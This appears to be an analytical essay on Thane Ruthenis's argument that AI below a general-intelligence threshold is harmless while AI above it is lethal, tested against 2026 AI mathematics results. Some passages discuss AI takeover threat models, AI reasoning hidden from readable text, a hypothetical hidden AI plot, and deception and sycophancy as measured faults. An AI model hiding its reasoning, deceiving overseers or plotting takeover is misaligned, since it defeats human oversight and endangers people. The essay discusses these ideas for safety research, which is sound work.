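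Ruthenis replied that universality would make a system self-sustaining. Below the threshold, a system needs experiments or a training signal to correct its heuristics whenever it enters a new field, while above it, the system can build one abstraction on another by thought alone. The commenter accepted that this could start a new feedback loop, but said that others already existed, such as better AI helping researchers build still better AI, and did not see why the new loop should be much more powerful. The commenter also noted that the discussion had shifted from a sudden change in capability to a sudden change in the rate of growth.

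A change in the rate of growth is easier to survive than a sudden jump in capability, though perhaps not by much. Suppose some measure of capability has been doubling every year, and a system at the threshold is two doublings short of being dangerous. At the old rate, researchers have two years to study the systems in between. If growth becomes ten times as fast, they have about ten weeks. They could get more time by slowing down, because the intermediate systems still exist, whereas a jump of two doublings would skip them.

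Ruthenis expected the new loop to win because he thought existing scientific data might already determine many discoveries that nobody has made. A superintelligence could find them by reasoning, without waiting for experiments. He cited protein folding, where AI found better methods than people had devised by hand. But those AI systems were narrow. Their success shows that there was more to learn from the data, but also that heuristics were enough to learn it, which is in tension with his claim that pre-AGI systems can't contribute much to research. The example also doesn't show how many other fields could advance without new experiments.

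Shah and colleagues base their plan on a similar distinction between jumps and fast growth. They expect no large jumps in general capability as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort increase fairly gradually. They allow that progress could still be fast in calendar time, and find it plausible that AI could automate research and set off runaway growth. They agree with Ruthenis about the danger of a real jump, and think developers would very likely have missed some major problem if AI went in one step from current chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete. But they conclude from base rates for such jumps and the record of AI so far that progress does not appear to be that discontinuous.

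Because of this, they think they can test their methods as capabilities grow, and they plan only for systems that might appear over the next several increases in scale. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Shah, the paper's first author, says his work usually looks between three months and five years ahead. The plan leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work.

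The record of smooth progress is good evidence against frequent jumps. It is weaker evidence against Ruthenis's view, because he predicts a single jump and believes that no system in the record had reached the threshold for it. An overhang would also allow one modest new idea to produce an enormous gain, which the assumption of continuity rules out. His view is therefore compatible with any amount of smooth progress up to now, which means that this progress gives no reason to believe it either.

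### Agents that reason in words

Herd, who spent about two decades in cognitive psychology and neuroscience before turning to alignment, replied to Ruthenis that the first AGI would probably be an agent built around a language model. His earlier *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* sets out the idea and compares a language model to a person with excellent automatic language skills but no goals, ability to plan or memory of events. Programmers had recently begun to add the missing parts as separate software.

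Herd expected these agents to become general gradually. They would search the web, experiment with their tools and store what they learned, and later use those records to retrain the language model, much as people turn knowledge into skill. Because the transition would be slow and much of the agents' thinking would be in ordinary language that people could read, he expected humanity to "get a few shots".

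His argument directly counters the idea of a weak AGI that nobody notices, since the part that plans would work in the open, but it depends on the text faithfully recording the system's reasoning. In another exchange, Ruthenis said that people's inner monologue is mostly a translation of thought that happens without words, and he would presumably say the same of a machine's. His suggestion that an AGI might use text to reprogram itself raises a different problem, because the text might have effects that a human reader couldn't see.

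Herd was not very optimistic either, putting the chance of catastrophe at around 50%. He expected agents that understood themselves to start reflecting on their values. He thought that an agent's strongest central value would survive this reflection, but that it would have to be exactly right.

### A roughly right start

Another commenter questioned whether anything except a short instruction has to be exactly right. Under this proposal, which *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner (my Case for Less Doom)* sets out at greater length, an AGI would have the goal of finding out what people value and acting on its best current understanding. It would need only a passable idea of what "human" and "values" mean at first, because it would correct its mistakes as it learned. The commenter thought the goal might fit into one short paragraph, perhaps with an equation, which experts could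 check very carefully.

The proposal relies on how evidence accumulates in probability theory. Suppose the AGI starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the correct account of human values. Ten independent observations, each twice as likely if that account is true, multiply its odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and make it slightly more likely than not. The method fails if the AGI assigns the correct account zero probability, or if its observations can't distinguish what people value from what they merely say or approve of.

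The commenter pointed out that value learning works only above the threshold, because the AGI has to be capable enough to do the research. The same ability that makes an AGI dangerous in Ruthenis's argument would therefore also let it repair its own goals. But the AGI must actually adopt the goal in the paragraph, and Ruthenis's doubts about trained-in values apply equally to that goal. As the commenter says, it must also not kill everyone while it is still learning. Developers would have to get both right before the AGI could correct anything else.

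## How the argument fares against language models

Ruthenis's argument depends on existing AI, which in practice means language models, being below the threshold. He admits in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* that these models "freak me out as much as they do anyone". Their answers often look like the work of a general intelligence, so he has to explain how a system without general intelligence could produce them.

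### Filling in the blanks

Ruthenis gives the example of a two-line prompt that states "vulpnftj = -1" and then asks for 3 + vulpnftj. A language model correctly answers 2, although its training data almost certainly never used that string as a variable. He supposes that the model contains something like a list of variables, with blanks for a name and a value. The model fills these in with the new string and −1, then uses a stored routine to do the arithmetic. On this account, the model has learned something, but only in a way that its training prepared it for.

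Ruthenis thinks language models do everything like this. The module for naming a variable sits below one for arithmetic equations, which sits below one for equations of any kind, and so on up to one for mathematical reasoning in general. Other trees of modules cover physics, philosophy and literary analysis. If someone asks for Genghis Khan's thoughts on the meaning of life, the model combines what it has stored about him with what it has stored about thirteenth-century philosophy. Such combinations can handle almost any prompt, but only gradient descent can add a module. Ruthenis concludes that language models have a lot of crystallized intelligence (stored knowledge and skills) but no fluid intelligence (the ability to work out new ones for an unfamiliar problem).

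This is a guess about what happens inside the network, and it's hard to check from outside. As Ruthenis points out, a model that can imitate a thousand authors can probably imitate one that a user has just made up, and a model that has mastered a hundred board games may well manage another. He concedes that in the limit this amounts to full general intelligence. But he compares this route to writing a table with an answer to every possible question, and expects developers to run out of data and computing power long before they get there.

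One commenter thought models already had fluid intelligence, since they can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. Ruthenis doubted that the research on this ability showed what it seemed to. He saw a less than 2% chance that GPT-4 had fluid intelligence or was a weak AGI.

Ruthenis was less sure about its successors. He was almost certain that a transformer could in principle run the algorithm for general intelligence, and about 70% confident that current training methods, or obvious tweaks to them, would not find it. That leaves about a 30% chance that they would, which is much more doubt than the post's tone suggests.

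### Useless or lethal

If Ruthenis is right about the modules, language models can't form the new concepts that important research needs. They would then be harmless under his view that an AI either contributes nothing new or is an existential threat, with "nothing in-between".

In 2023, Ruthenis's evidence that language models belonged there was mostly an impression. Their ideas seemed "stale" to him, and they had produced no scientific breakthroughs or business ideas that transformed the economy. That was a fair description of GPT-4. But the dilemma also covers all future systems, and one AI that did valuable new research without being able to overpower anyone would refute it.

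### Testing a model on discoveries it hasn't seen

Inventing a new game and seeing whether a model can play it proves little, because the game may be close to ones the model already knows. Asking it to invent a new field of science would be conclusive, but Ruthenis thinks only a strongly superintelligent system could do it, and by then it would be too late to ask. In the comments he considered a test between these extremes:

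1. Train a model only on what humanity knew up to some past date.
2. List the scientific discoveries that people made after that date.
3. See whether the model can make them too.

If the interval is short, most of the thinking behind each discovery is already in the training data. A biologist who needs an unfamiliar idea from physics may have to work it out from first principles. A language model has absorbed both subjects and may only have to connect them, so its success wouldn't show that it can form new concepts. With a long interval, such as 1940 to 2020, connecting known ideas wouldn't be enough, but most people would fail too. The test would then detect only genius, and Ruthenis thinks a machine with a genius's abilities would already be an extinction threat. He thinks a suitable interval should exist in between, but doubts that anyone could find it.

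His answer to another commenter avoids this problem. Researchers would choose a branch of mathematics so obscure that the model couldn't pick it up from general knowledge, and remove everything written about it after a certain date. They would then guide the model through the later discoveries in small steps. No step would require genius, but the model couldn't make all the discoveries at once, so it could finish only by building on concepts it had formed along the way.

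This is a much better test, because a competent person should be able to do most of the steps. Its weakness is that if a hint already contains the new concept, the researchers have done the hard part themselves. They would need to choose the hints in advance and check how far people get with the same help.

According to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Demis Hassabis has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The step is so large that success would be hard to explain as connecting known ideas, though on Ruthenis's view it would come too late to serve as a warning. Failure would show very little, since almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed too.

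A commenter on *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform* suggested a more useful test. Developers would train a model on data that excludes general relativity, give it one textbook on the subject, and then assign it research tasks that a good graduate student could handle. Students regularly manage this, so a model's failure would be informative. The commenter expected language models to fail.

### What Ruthenis has said since

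In December 2023, Ruthenis wrote in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that developers could make language models a thousand times bigger without any risk of their ending the world. He said the models would also never invent whole new fields of science, because "the same limit" restricted both their danger and their ability. He worried that a researcher might correctly conclude that language models are safe, change the design slightly to get past some limitation, and keep relying on a conclusion that no longer holds.

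One commenter doubted that usefulness and danger were so closely linked, and argued that perfectly aligned systems no cleverer than people, but cheap and a hundred times as fast, could do more alignment research in a year than humanity had done so far. The commenter also gave about a 15% chance that AI could automate research while doing all its serious planning in text that people could read. Ruthenis conceded that his title might have been too strong, but mostly stood by it.

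*A Bear Case*, published in March 2025, contains Ruthenis's most detailed forecasts. He expected language models to become useful tools and nothing more. He thought reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good answers, would help mainly in subjects where answers are easy to check. He also predicted that reports of AI making discoveries by itself would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. He complained that in one such case the scientists had done about 90% of the work, by his estimate, when they chose a problem they already knew to be ripe, and had then picked the right idea from the many the AI suggested.

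He made an exception for mathematics. He didn't expect longer chains of reasoning to solve it, but he wrote that if they did, "it might invalidate the rest of my predictions".

Six months later, he commented on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). He had been using the latest models for mathematics and programming, and was surer than ever that they would not scale to AGI. He still gave about a 20% chance that language models would transform the world, set off runaway technological change or kill everyone. They might automate the kind of AI research that developers already do, and this might eventually produce a model that could wipe out humanity without being an AGI. He compared such a model to an immense flowchart that lists the right action for every situation. It would behave like a general intelligence without working like one, though he doubted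 that anyone could afford to build one big enough.

This is a larger change than Ruthenis seems to recognise. If a flowchart can kill everyone and automate AI research, lacking the general-intelligence component doesn't make a system safe or useless. The threshold might still exist as a fact about how minds work, but it would no longer determine which systems are dangerous or useful.

### Mathematics in 2026

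In July 2025 the mathematician Daniel Litt asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was clearly on the horizon and answered "Obviously not" (quoted in Willison 2025). In January 2026, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, he still thought AI was at about the level of a contest problem. That May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points.

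In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had disproved the Jacobian conjecture with the company's model Fable. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to Ott-Heinrich Keller's work in 1939, is about polynomial functions that move points in space. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a function stretches or shrinks space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial function can reverse the movement, so two points can never end up in the same place.

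The counterexample has three variables. If *u* stands for 1 + *xy*, it moves the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to

( *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(3*u* + 1),  *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(3*u* + 1),  2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* ).

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 2, −16), (1, −1, 5) and (−1, 2, 8) all map to (0, 2, 0). Anyone can check this by hand, though nobody had found such an example in 87 years.

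That August, the evaluation group METR reviewed several well-known lists of open problems for *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). METR found three problems on the lists that people had solved with AI that year, including the Jacobian conjecture. It thought AI had probably sped up mathematical discovery, but found the effect hard to measure.

A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, followed on 20 November. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) describes how Alpöge released the proof, which he had found with Claude, Anthropic's AI. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

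Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Because the direction was partly human, the proof is not a clean test of what an AI can discover alone. Still, Ruthenis's complaints from 2025 hardly apply. Nobody knew that the problem was ready to be solved, since mathematicians had been working on it for 167 years, and a computer has checked the proof, so it doesn't depend on a generous reader.

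This is strong evidence against the dilemma. Language models have helped to produce new mathematics of the highest importance and have not taken over the world. The forecast in *A Bear Case* that such reports would prove misleading was wrong, at least in mathematics. Ruthenis made an exception to his other forecasts in case mathematics is solved. One theorem doesn't meet that condition, but it comes close enough that those forecasts deserve another look.

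### Are the results only recombinations?

Ruthenis answered in the 2026 shortform post that every AI result in mathematics so far was "conceptually stale". In his view, the results were counterexamples and similar constructions that took enormous labour, but AI had assembled them from known pieces in predictable ways. He wrote the post before the Riemann proof but after a series of other successes, including an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of a $1 million prize problem.

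He thought it significant that AI had achieved something as big as the Navier–Stokes result before it had produced even a small new concept. If new concepts were just a harder version of the same work, he would expect small ones to come first. One commenter proposed a way to tell the two kinds of work apart. Other experts have to struggle for days or months to learn a new way of thinking before they can follow a great mathematician's original work. The commenter thought that mathematicians with the right background could understand AI results immediately.

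Other observers' descriptions of the results partly support him. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* describes combining ideas from different areas as one of the most striking strengths of AI models and gives the Erdős results as examples, but considers the Jacobian counterexample different in kind. Nature reports that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve another of Erdős's problems, number 1196, with a strategy that surprised specialists. A surprising strategy may still consist of known parts, but so do many of the human proofs that mathematicians admire.

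The Riemann proof also doesn't fit his description very well, because it shows that a general claim has no exceptions, while a counterexample only has to exhibit one. The proof could still turn out to be an elaborate arrangement of known methods. But in 2023 Ruthenis argued that a system without general intelligence would contribute nothing of value. If such a system can settle the Riemann hypothesis by recombining known ideas, it can contribute a great deal, and the reason for dismissing automated research becomes much weaker.

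His view of language models holds up better outside mathematics. The blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported in August that models had finished two Pokémon games, one in about 50 hours. That is progress on the sort of long task where, in 2025, Ruthenis had said AI agents got stuck in loops. But the blogger was sure that no AI had yet organised a typical wedding for 100 guests from start to finish, and attributed this to poor reliability and judgment.

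### Can AI do alignment research?

Alignment research matters most to Ruthenis's conclusion, because he wants people to solve the problem without help from AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work on ten measurable faults, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

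Ruthenis could accept this without changing his mind. The faults were in systems he would call pre-AGI, and the researchers had already decided what to measure. He expects such methods to work on those systems and then fail on an AGI. But the experiment contradicts his broader claim that pre-AGI research assistants won't produce useful results, unless "useful" means only useful for aligning an AGI.

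AI is worse at judging which research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this in *TASTE* with 92 pairs of safety proposals, asking models to pick the one in each pair that experts preferred. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%, with a standard error of about five points for that many pairs, so the best model was only about two standard errors better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it.

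This fits an observation in *A Bear Case*, where Ruthenis wrote that language models seemed to lack only the ability to recognise good ideas, and that this had looked easy to fix for years but no one had fixed it. It also helps explain why mathematics progressed so much faster. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but nothing comparable can check whether an alignment proposal would work on a superintelligence. The gap is real, but a shortage of reliable feedback would produce it even if no component were missing.

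### The unnoticed weak AGI

A defender of the 2023 argument could also answer that Claude may be the weak AGI that Ruthenis warned nobody would notice. That would preserve the threshold, but the dilemma would still fail. A weak AGI relies almost entirely on heuristics. If they produced the Riemann proof, valuable research doesn't require general intelligence. If the general-intelligence component produced it, a system with general intelligence has done valuable research while still too weak to overpower its makers.

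The defender could reply that the system is already dangerous but hasn't acted. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is the best evidence on this. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that this was true, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

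If METR is right, the models of July 2026 could help to settle a famous conjecture but were too limited to cause a catastrophe, a combination Ruthenis thought impossible. The review supports his fear that people are relying on their systems' weakness for safety. It also doesn't establish the safety of whatever model Alpöge used four months later.

Ruthenis now thinks a takeover might not require original ideas. When a commenter pressed him on this in 2026, he answered that an AI would need long-term strategy and the ability to stay on course, which he thought language models lacked. Without these abilities, he expected a hidden AI plot to cause a major disaster, such as a huge AI cult, before people noticed and stopped it. Another commenter asked whether coordinating thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem hadn't already shown such strategy.

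The weak-AGI answer makes the thesis very hard to test. Ruthenis gave at most a 2% probability that GPT-4 was a weak AGI, which is odds of 1 to 49. Even odds would require evidence 49 times as likely to come from a weak AGI as from a large stock of heuristics. But if the two behave almost identically, as he says they do, nearly everything a model does is about equally likely either way, and the odds hardly move. A defender could also explain any result by calling every ordinary one a recombination and every surprising one a sign of weak AGI.

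Ruthenis's test with obscure mathematics offers a way out of this problem, as long as someone says in advance what a pass would mean. His 2026 claim does too, because a new concept from an AI would count against it. Mathematicians can look for one in the Riemann proof, which now exists in a version of 76,000 lines. If they have to learn a new way of thinking to follow it, his description of language models would be in doubt, though they would also have to work out how much of the new thinking was Alpöge's. Ruthenis would not find that result reassuring. He wrote that if models can keep producing new concepts in mathematics without limit, they may be able to do so everywhere, including in the design of their successors.
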